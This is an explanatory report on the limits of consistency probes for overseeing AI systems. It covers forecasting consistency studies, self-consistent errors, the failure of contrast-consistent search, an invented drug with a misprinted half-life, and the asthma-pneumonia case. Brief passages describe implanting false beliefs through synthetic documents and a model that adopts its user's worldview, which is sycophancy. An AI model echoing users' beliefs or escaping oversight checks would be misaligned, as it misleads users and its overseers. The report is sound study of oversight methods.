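# AI Systems That Pass Every Consistency Probe and Are Still Systematically Wrong

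## What consistency probes test and what a pass leaves open

A consistency probe is a test in which an overseer compares an AI system's answers with each other, without knowing which of them is correct. Overseers usually grade a system against an answer key, but for many tasks nobody has one. Chess engines evaluate positions at too high a level for any human to check move by move. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked before 2035. Judges disagree about who should get bail, and once a court has jailed a suspect, nobody can find out whether he would have offended again. Researchers call supervising AI systems under such conditions scalable oversight. Overseers can still compare answers in these cases, because doing so requires only the answers and some logic.

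An overseer can detect some errors with little knowledge of the subject, as an example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) shows. Suppose a model, forecasting three years ahead, gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without getting through its group. If the model gives 40%, the overseer can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without judging how good Argentina is.

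But a system's answers can be consistent with each other and still be false. Such a system would pass every comparison between its answers, so those comparisons alone would never reveal its errors. How likely this is depends on what the probes examine.

### Kinds of probe

The simplest consistency probe is resampling, which means asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answer changes. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model with no firm answer tends to give different ones. If ten requests for the date of a minor treaty produce six different years, at least five of those years are wrong. Resampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning each time it is asked. As models grew, errors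 that vary from sample to sample became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent. All four types of detection method in the study struggled with self-consistent errors.

A paraphrase probe rewords a question without changing its meaning. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the Cavendish will lose its majority of world banana exports by 2035 should give 30% again when asked whether its share will drop below half by then.

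A negation probe checks whether a model's answers to a question and its opposite are consistent. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half of the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or less must add up to one. Models still break this simple rule. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions with four logical rewordings each and put them to several models in April 2026. One rewording of "Are cats mammals?" asks whether it is not the case that it is not true that they are. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning switched off, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Contrapositives and double negations caused most of the failures, while changes of grammatical voice caused almost none. The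 reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions. This measure mixes accuracy with consistency, because a question counts only if all five answers are correct. An overseer without an answer key could check only whether the five answers were consistent with each other. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also found low negation consistency across model families, and found that larger models were not always more consistent.

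The same idea extends from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. The chance that a candidate wins by at least 5% of the vote cannot exceed the chance that she wins by at least 1%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out that forecasting systems commonly break rules this simple because they take each question separately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, assembled ten such rules, including the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both. They measure all violations in the same unit, the profit a trader could lock in whatever happens if the forecaster's probabilities were betting prices. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation scores about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing.

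An overseer can also calculate an answer from the model's other answers and compare it with the model's direct answer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with questions whose answer depends on something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a source being careful, and gives a claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's probability should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the model's direct answer is 0.70, its answers depend on how the question is broken up. Potash put every question in a separate call so that the model could not see its other answers and make them consistent.

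Cross-examination is the least mechanical of the probes. A questioner, human or machine, follows up on an answer and looks for a statement that undermines it. For example, if a model says a bridge will bear 40 tonnes, the questioner asks which part would fail first and under what load. The answer "the northern bearing, at 35 tonnes" would contradict the original claim. Fluri and colleagues associate this technique with "soft" inconsistencies, which do not break a strict rule, so someone has to judge them.

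A battery is the fixed set of consistency probes that an overseer applies to a system, and "passes every probe" always means every probe in a stated battery. The battery has to be stated because consistency under one rule carries over poorly to another. On the English questions of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never judged a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. On other English questions, where a larger dose of some cause should move the probability steadily in one direction, the same three models got the order backwards in 29 to 33% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to think of the opposite question before answering, its serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The forecaster that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025)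 trained by reinforcement learning improved on most of the checks that Paleka and colleagues had devised but got worse on negation.

### Why the inference runs one way

Fluri and colleagues put all of these probes into one form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and f the model, so that f(x₁) is its answer to the first of them. The overseer needs two conditions that a human can verify: a condition P on the questions and a condition Q on the answers, such that whenever P holds of the questions, Q holds of the true answers, whatever these may be. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

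P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

For negation, P is "x₂ is the opposite of x₁" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to one". When P holds, the true answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers break Q, the overseer learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

In 2023, consistency probes found failures in some strong systems. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human, scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change the game, but across 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master game, Leela put Black's chances at 68%, recommended a move, and put them at 0% once Black had played it. Searching eight times as much reduced the failures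 by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Language models were far less consistent when forecasting. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found strong negation violations in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. On Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, the figures were 68.6% and 58.8%. To measure chance variation, they also repeated the identical question four times, and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

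A pass doesn't support an equally strong conclusion. Answers that satisfy Q share a property with the true answers, but many false answers share it too. Fluri and colleagues write of their own method: "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". In their third experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, and then for altered versions of the same suspects with a better or a worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect and granted it to a version with a worse record. It was otherwise fairly consistent. They suggest this is because the files contained only a handful of features, so the model could get by with simple rules, which are mostly consistent. For example, a judge who granted bail to everyone, or to no one, would be perfectly consistent on this test. They caution that the model's decisions were "not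 necessarily *correct* from a legal perspective".

The smallest possible case has two statements and one rule. Let A be "the candidate wins by at least 5%" and B "the candidate wins by at least 1%". The rule is that A implies B, so of the four ways to answer the pair with yes or no, only yes to A with no to B fails. If the candidate wins by 3%, the correct answers are no to A and yes to B, but a system that answers yes to both or no to both also passes. Further rules would reduce the number of passing combinations, and the correct one would always be among them. But the rules leave a single combination only if they determine every answer by themselves, and an overseer with rules that strong could in principle work out the answers without asking the system.

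Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 between the combined measures of inconsistency and forecasting error. But that correlation describes only forecasters that people had already built, and it is easy to describe one that doesn't fit the pattern. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes their rules for paraphrase, negation and averaging over evidence. Checking the rest of their list shows that it passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the other three because they require products or sums of probabilities that don't equal 50%. For example, multiplying two 50% answers gives 25%.

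In more recent work, Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing an inconsistent forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Two of the simpler repairs removed every violation they measured. One, which moves the forecasts onto the set of consistent ones, improved the Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome) by 2.8%. The other, which uses a language model without special training, made the score 4% worse. The consistency checks therefore could not distinguish the repair that improved accuracy from the one that reduced it.

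Potash could measure both coherence and accuracy because its questions had exact true probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of seven models in October 2026. Their direct answers differed from the ones derived from their other answers by less than two percentage points on average, and nearly all the models passed the simpler checks nearly everywhere. Yet even where GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and derived answers agreed almost exactly, its direct answer missed the truth by 0.25 on the log-odds scale, which is about six percentage points for probabilities near one half. Potash gives an inequality that explains why disagreement reveals error but agreement doesn't rule it out. The distance between the direct and the derived answer cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. If they are 0.5 apart, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. If they are equal,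 the inequality only requires the two errors to add up to at least 0, which is true of any two answers.

All this matters more if developers begin to train models for consistency, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge them to.

### Contrast-consistent search

Even when a model's answers are consistent but false, the model may still represent the truth internally, and consistency may help to find it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on this idea, called contrast-consistent search. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier to detect features of the text from them. The papers call such a classifier a "probe", but this report calls it an "activation classifier" to avoid confusion with consistency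 probes.

The method takes a yes/no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the classifier cannot simply learn to spot the last word. Finally it trains a classifier p, which turns the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true. No human supplies any labels. The training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

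[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A classifier could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, but the right-hand term discourages this because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. Burns and colleagues expected a classifier with a low loss to track truth, because truth has this structure and, they supposed, few other features in a language model do. Across ten datasets, their method reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When they misled one model with a run of wrongly answered questions, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

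Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the supposition about structure was mistaken. Their first theorem covers any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, even if h has nothing to do with the answer. The classifier defined by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of zero, the best possible, and its verdict on each question is h. Substituting these values into the loss makes the left-hand term [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The right-hand term becomes [min{h, 1 − h}]², which is also 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.

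Two example questions from Burns and colleagues are enough for a check: "Are cats mammals?" (yes) and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" (no).

| What the classifier tracks | Cats: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Sum: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Whether the question has fewer than ten words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question contains a digit | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
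| Nothing (0.5 every time) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

The classifier that looks for digits gets both questions wrong. Reversing its answers would fix this, and Burns and colleagues knew that their loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes". But reversal does not fix the classifier that counts words, which gets one question right and one wrong either way. Its loss is still as low as that of a classifier that gets both right.

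The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them, or even that a classifier of the simple kind used in practice could express them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that which feature the classifier learns depends on the inductive biases of the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model. The classifier could learn truth because it is the most prominent feature. Their objection is that nothing in the loss favours truth, and their experiments suggest that the classifier often learns something else. They appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to a set of film reviews, and many of the classifiers trained on the language model Chinchilla learned to tell the two words apart and did no better than chance on the reviews. In other experiments the classifiers learned the opinion of a character in the prompt. They also found that contrast-consistent search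 made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, which suggests that the good results of 2022 owed less to the consistency condition than its inventors thought.

### A drug with the wrong half-life

An invented drug makes it possible to compare different ways of being consistently wrong. It leaves the blood exponentially, with a half-life of 6 hours, which means that the concentration in the blood halves every 6 hours. Its volume of distribution is 40 litres. (This is the volume that links dose to concentration: a dose of 400 mg, injected all at once, gives 400/40 = 10 mg per litre at the start.) The concentration t hours after a single dose is therefore

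C(t) = (dose / 40) × 2^(−t/T),

where T is the half-life. The true T is 6. Four AI systems, each for a reason of its own, all say 12.

The overseers have no laboratory and do not know the half-life, but they do have a battery of five kinds of probe. For resampling, they ask for the half-life twenty times. For paraphrase, they ask how long the level in the blood takes to fall by half. For negation, they ask whether the half-life is longer than 9 hours, and then whether it is 9 hours or shorter. For the probability rules, they ask for the chance that it exceeds 9 hours and the chance that it exceeds 10, and check that the second figure is no larger than the first. The remaining probes are arithmetic questions about a single dose. The battery does not include cross-examination or any question about repeated doses.

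| Question about a single dose of 400 mg | With a half-life of 12 hours | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration at the start | 10 mg/l | 10 mg/l |
| Concentration after 6 hours | 7.1 mg/l | 5 mg/l |
| Concentration after 12 hours | 5 mg/l | 2.5 mg/l |
| Concentration after 24 hours | 2.5 mg/l | 0.63 mg/l |
| Time until 1.25 mg/l remains | 36 hours | 18 hours |

Every answer in the middle column except the first is wrong, but no two of them conflict. An overseer who calculates the half-life from the concentrations at 12 and 24 hours gets 12 hours, the same half-life the system gave. The formula holds for any positive T, so the answers will agree with one another whatever value of T the system uses. A system that used a half-life of 3 or 40 hours would pass the same probes.

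The errors in that column also have a pattern. The time is too long by a factor of two, and the concentrations are too high by a factor of 2^(t/12), which is two after 12 hours and four after 24. A system is systematically wrong when its errors form a pattern that follows from one underlying cause, here a single false number. Consistency probes are good at catching scattered slips, which lack such a pattern. If a system had said "12 hours" and then, by a slip, 0.63 mg per litre after 24 hours, the overseers would have seen four halvings in a day instead of two and known that something was wrong. Patterned errors are common enough in real models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that the models it covers consistently overestimated how long scientific advances would take.

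To expose a system that is wrong in this way, the overseers need evidence beyond comparisons among its answers, such as a measurement, a later outcome or an inspection of its internals. Which kind they need depends on why the system outputs 12.

One system has a coherent but false picture of its domain. It uses the wrong rate for the body's elimination of the drug and reasons correctly from there. Another has adopted the worldview of its user, who believes the body eliminates the drug slowly, and it would tell a different user something else. A third answers inside a frame (a fiction, role, period or persona) in which the half-life is 12 hours. The fourth sorts the world into different categories from those of its overseers, an ontology mismatch, and 12 hours is the correct figure for what it calls the half-life.

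## A model with a coherent but false picture of one domain

Suppose a printer's error changed a drug's half-life from 6 hours to 12 hours in a standard handbook of medicines, and nobody noticed. Other handbooks copied the entry, lecturers wrote exam questions around it, and a website built a dosing calculator on it. A developer then trained a language model on all these texts. Training adjusts a model until it predicts its texts well, and every text that mentions the half-life gives 12 hours, so the model does too. The model accurately learned what its texts contained, so the training did not go wrong in the ordinary sense.

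The copying matters as much as the misprint. If one text had given 12 hours and two hundred had given 6, the model would probably have learned 6 or alternated between the two, which resampling would have revealed. The copies also include dosing tables and worked exam answers calculated from the misprint, so they are fully consistent with it. The model learned the correct general formulas of pharmacology from texts about thousands of other drugs, so it can calculate whatever the tables leave out.

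### What follows from twelve hours

The overseers' battery covered only single doses, so suppose they now extend it to a patient who takes 400 mg every 12 hours. Each dose raises the concentration by 10 mg per litre at once, and between doses the concentration falls to a fraction 2^(−12/T) of its peak, where T is the half-life. With a T of 12 the successive peaks are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 mg per litre, and they level off at a value P that satisfies

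P = 10 + P × 2^(−12/T), so P = 10 / (1 − 2^(−12/T)).

This gives 20 mg per litre for the model's half-life, which is twice the first peak, and 13.3 mg per litre for the true half-life, which is 1.33 times the first peak.

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug in an hour. It equals 0.693 × V / T, where V is the volume of distribution (40 litres), T is the half-life, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The model's figure is therefore 0.693 × 40 / 12, or about 2.3 litres an hour, and the true figure is 4.6.

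| Quantity | With a half-life of 12 hours | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a dose left after 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| Clearance | 2.3 l/h | 4.6 l/h |
| Peak at steady state, 400 mg every 12 hours | 20 mg/l | 13.3 mg/l |
| Lowest level at steady state | 10 mg/l | 3.3 mg/l |
| Average level at steady state | 14.4 mg/l | 7.2 mg/l |
| Infusion rate that holds the level at 10 mg/l | 23 mg/h | 46 mg/h |

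An overseer can check these answers against each other in three ways. The lowest level should be the peak minus the 10 mg per litre that the next dose adds, and 20 − 10 is 10. It should also be the peak times the share left after 12 hours, and 50% of 20 is 10. At steady state the body removes the drug as fast as the patient takes it, so the average level times the clearance should equal 400/12, or about 33 mg an hour, and 14.4 × 2.3 is about 33. The correct column also passes all three checks. But a patient whose doctor sets the infusion at 23 mg an hour will have 5 mg per litre in the blood instead of 10.

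These checks succeed for the same reason as the single-dose ones, so a hundred more questions of this kind would only test whether the model can do the arithmetic, not whether it has the right half-life.

### Where the error has to stop

The clearance formula also shows why a coherent model can't be wrong about the half-life alone. If T is 12 and V is 40, the clearance has to be 2.3, and a model that gave the true 4.6 would contradict itself. To stay coherent, the model also has to be wrong about every quantity that a formula ties to the half-life, then about the quantities tied to those, and so on until the error reaches a fact that the model has right.

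Suppose that only the kidneys remove this drug, and only by filtration. Human kidneys filter about 7.2 litres of blood plasma an hour, but they filter out only the part of a drug that is not bound to proteins, called the free fraction. The clearance is the free fraction times 7.2 litres an hour. The true clearance of 4.6 litres an hour requires a free fraction of 64%. The model's clearance of 2.3 litres an hour requires either a free fraction of 32% or, if the free fraction is 64%, kidneys that filter only 3.6 litres an hour.

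The error is very unlikely to have spread to the filtration rate, which appears in thousands of texts on the kidneys that never mention this drug. A model that halved it would also be wrong about every other drug that leaves the body this way. The free fraction is specific to this drug, so the error could have spread to it. If the handbooks printed the measured value, the model learned 64%, and an overseer who asks separately for the free fraction, the filtration rate and the clearance will get 64%, 7.2 and 2.3. Since 64% of 7.2 is 4.6, these answers are inconsistent, and the overseer has found the problem without drawing any blood. But if a textbook author calculated the free fraction from the misprinted half-life, the model learned 32%, and the answers agree.

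The model can thus fail a probe only if the probe links at least one false figure to correct ones. The overseers don't know which figures are false, and they can make such a link only if they know a formula that connects the figures, such as the one for filtration. Even then they learn only that one of three figures is wrong. To find errors among figures that no known formula links to correct ones, they need a measurement. According to the model, a blood sample taken 12 hours after a single dose of 400 mg should contain 5 mg per litre, but it will actually contain 2.5. The gap between the two values is largest at 12 hours, because t hours after the dose it is 10(x − x²) mg per litre, where x = 2^(−t/12), and this is largest when x is one half.

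### Errors that real models repeat

Researchers have mostly looked for such errors with the simplest probe, resampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. For each question, the researchers recorded one answer with the randomness switched off and 15 more with moderate randomness. They called a wrong answer self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, which they judged by checking whether the answers in every pair implied each other. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied between samples but no fewer self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were ones that resampling can't find.

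The study also rated several detectors, which give each answer a suspicion score. It measured the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. It ran each detector on two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, which were all self-consistent in one set and all varied in the other. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the science questions.

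| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigned to its own words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Spread of meanings across repeated samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Activation classifier | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Activation classifier plus a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Measuring the spread of meanings does worse than guessing here, and its score fell to 0.36 for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. This follows almost by definition, because the errors in the test set don't vary while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector rates the correct answers as more likely to be wrong. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative because none of them compares samples.

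The activation classifier did best, but the researchers trained it on answers they had already marked as right or wrong, and the drug's overseers have no such answers. They would have to train it on a different field. When the researchers trained it on trivia and used it on science, its score on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

The bottom row of the table shows the study's own proposal. The researchers fed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores. They had noticed that models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the score from 0.825 to 0.836, a Llama model of the same size raised it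 to 0.845, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. A second model that had learned from the same misprinted handbooks would presumably help much less. More recent models may also share more errors than the 9.6% figure suggests. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that two current model families shared consistent errors on finance questions 3.5 times as often as expected by chance.

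A self-consistent error is much narrower than a false picture of a domain, because the definition covers only one question at a time. A model that gives the same wrong half-life sixteen times may still give the correct clearance, and one division then exposes the error. The drug model, by contrast, gives a clearance that matches its half-life. Finding out how close real models come to this would require asking them related questions as well as repeated ones.

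Zhang and colleagues tested part of this in finance. They took 800 questions from professional finance exams and a set of financial calculations, and varied them in ten ways, including paraphrasing, translating into other languages, shuffling the answer options, adding irrelevant text and negating the question. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 8.7% of the resulting cases wrong. In 60% of these wrong cases, the answers scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale with a maximum of 1, and in most of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold caught few additional errors, because most of the consistent errors were already at or near perfect agreement. Inconsistent cases still had about eight times the odds of being wrong, and keeping only the consistent cases cut the error rate by about a third. But most of the variants leave the question itself the same,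 and the probe doesn't test whether a model with the wrong bond yield also has the wrong bond price that would follow from it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way across different tasks. For instance, they asked a model to produce an example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new prompt whether the example qualified. Across ten models and 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes in a collection of physician-confirmed errors, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. But within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell from 1.12 to 0.15, well within chance), so the result depends on comparing ten models that differ in many other ways.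 Mancoridis and Hitzig also say that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves whatever it reads would look consistent on many of these tests.

*Too Consistent to Detect* suggests two possible causes, widespread misconceptions in the training texts and biases from later training, but tests neither. The misprint is an example of the first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a contributing factor by experiment. The Qwen3 models can answer directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, using the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems),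 typically by about 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The models also made far fewer errors when they reasoned.

This fits the drug example. A model that recalls each figure from a different text may mix values derived from the misprint with correct ones. A model that recalls only the half-life and calculates everything else will arrive at the same false picture each time, and the better it calculates, the more coherent that picture will be. Althoubi's experiment did not test this directly, because it compared repeated answers to one problem rather than answers to linked problems.

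### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-documented case of a false pattern that ordinary testing missed predates language models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 (on the scale used for the detectors above), while logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.77.

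A less accurate program, which learned explicit rules from the same records, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was in the data, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for these patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

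Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are cases kept back from training, but this could not reveal the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. The hospitals in the study treated asthmatics intensively, so the death rate among asthmatics was 5% in both the training data and the held-out data. A model that predicts 5% is exactly right on both. It is wrong only about patients who stay at home, and neither set included any. The held-out data record how many patients died with the care they received, but the doctors needed to know how many would die without it.

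The neural network would have done no worse on consistency probes. It gives the same patient the same risk every time, and it can apply the asthma pattern uniformly to young and old. One probe would have caught the error by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking that the predicted risk did not go down. This probe has the form of a consistency check, but it relies on the medical knowledge that asthma does not lower the risk, which somebody has to supply from outside the model. Somebody also has to think of testing asthma, which was one of 46 items in the patients' records.

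The mistake came to light because people could read one of the models. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same project, reports that the researchers took the odd rule to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern and suggested the reason. The researchers then assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern as well. They knew several ways to repair it, but decided against the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could correct that error by changing one number.

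Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 patients from that project. The model shows the effect of each item in a separate graph. It had the best held-out score of the five methods they compared, and it had learned the asthma pattern. Its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate.

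A blood sample would refute the misprint, but more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the asthma rule, because it accurately summarizes what happened there. To find the problem, an overseer needs to observe patients who received different care, which would usually be unethical to arrange, or look inside the model and ask somebody who knows the subject.

### Models trained only on old texts

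A misprint can make a model wrong about one drug, but researchers have recently built models whose whole picture of the world is out of date, by training them only on texts from before a certain year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English texts from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller one, TypewriterLM, on texts from 1700 to 1913. Other examples include the Ranke-4B family, whose cut-offs run from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). These models differ from modern models prompted to act as if they lived in another century, since such prompting does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

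Doctors first treated a diabetic patient with insulin in 1922. A model that had perfectly learned the medicine of 1913 would recommend a strict diet for a child with severe diabetes, describe the diet as a way of gaining time, and predict that the child would die within a few years. These answers support one another, and an overseer in 1913 would have found nothing wrong with them. A modern overseer can see the error only because insulin treatment came after the texts the model learned from.

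The cut-offs shape what the models learn. Both teams measured prediction error on descriptions of historical events, and for both models the error rises around the cut-off and stays higher for later events. It stays flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model that Luo and colleagues used for comparison. Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain historical events and date them. The models got almost nothing right about events after their cut-offs, at most 0.1% by the strict standard.

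However, they also got little right about earlier events. TypewriterLM, in its best version, explained and dated 6.2% of them correctly, and talkie managed 34.5%. A model that gets most events of its own period wrong will probably contradict itself for that reason alone. Some facts about later events also leaked into the training texts. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. Their filter had dated these publications by the first volume. Each leak adds a correct fact about later history to an outdated picture, so a probe could find a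 contradiction.

Both teams tested what their models had learned but not whether the answers agreed with each other, so it is unknown how a period model would do on a battery of consistency probes. Their models do show that the choice of training texts alone, without any instructions, can determine a model's picture of the whole world.

Researchers have also implanted false facts deliberately. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on many machine-written documents that treated a false claim as established. The models often applied the claim to related questions and kept asserting it when challenged. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, as one would expect if errors stop spreading where they conflict with facts the model has right.

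### Are real models too patchy for this?

The drug model works out everything from one number. If real models don't work like that, their false beliefs will have gaps and exceptions that probes will find. Two studies led by the economist and computer scientist Keyon Vafa support this objection.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost never proposed an illegal turn, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. When two different routes led to the same crossing, the models often treated it as two different places. When the researchers forced a detour on about one turn in a hundred, one model went from reaching its destination nearly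 every time to reaching it about two thirds of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite the study as evidence that models can do well on tests of a world model and then fail on related but subtly different tasks.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions accurately. Newton's law of gravitation produces such orbits, so a model with a coherent picture of them should have something like that law. The researchers then trained the model further to output the forces between the bodies and looked for the formula that best fit its outputs. The formula was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

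In the drug example, this suggests that a model might give 12 hours for the half-life because most of its training texts do, but still reproduce a correct value here and there. For instance, its training texts may have included the original clinical trial report, with 2.5 mg per litre in the column for 12 hours. Each correct value among the false ones adds another place where a probe could find a contradiction.

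The chance that consistency probes expose a model's false half-life depends on how many related quantities the model has right. Suppose it has the correct value for one in ten of these quantities, scattered at random, and values that fit a false half-life of 12 hours for the rest. A probe that compares two of the quantities fails if exactly one is correct, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The probability that twenty probes on separate pairs all pass is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%, so the overseers would almost certainly notice an inconsistency. If only one value in a hundred is correct, each probe fails with a probability of about 2%, and all twenty pass about two times out of three. Probes are therefore much more likely to expose the error in subjects that many independent sources describe than in subjects where nearly all the texts go back to one source.

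A failed probe would also be weaker evidence of a false picture than it seems. The orbit model predicted the planets' positions correctly even though its forces were incoherent. If models are that patchy, a false picture is less likely to pass every probe, but models will also fail probes on subjects where their main answers are right. The overseers would then have a long list of contradictions and no way to tell which of them point to a false half-life.

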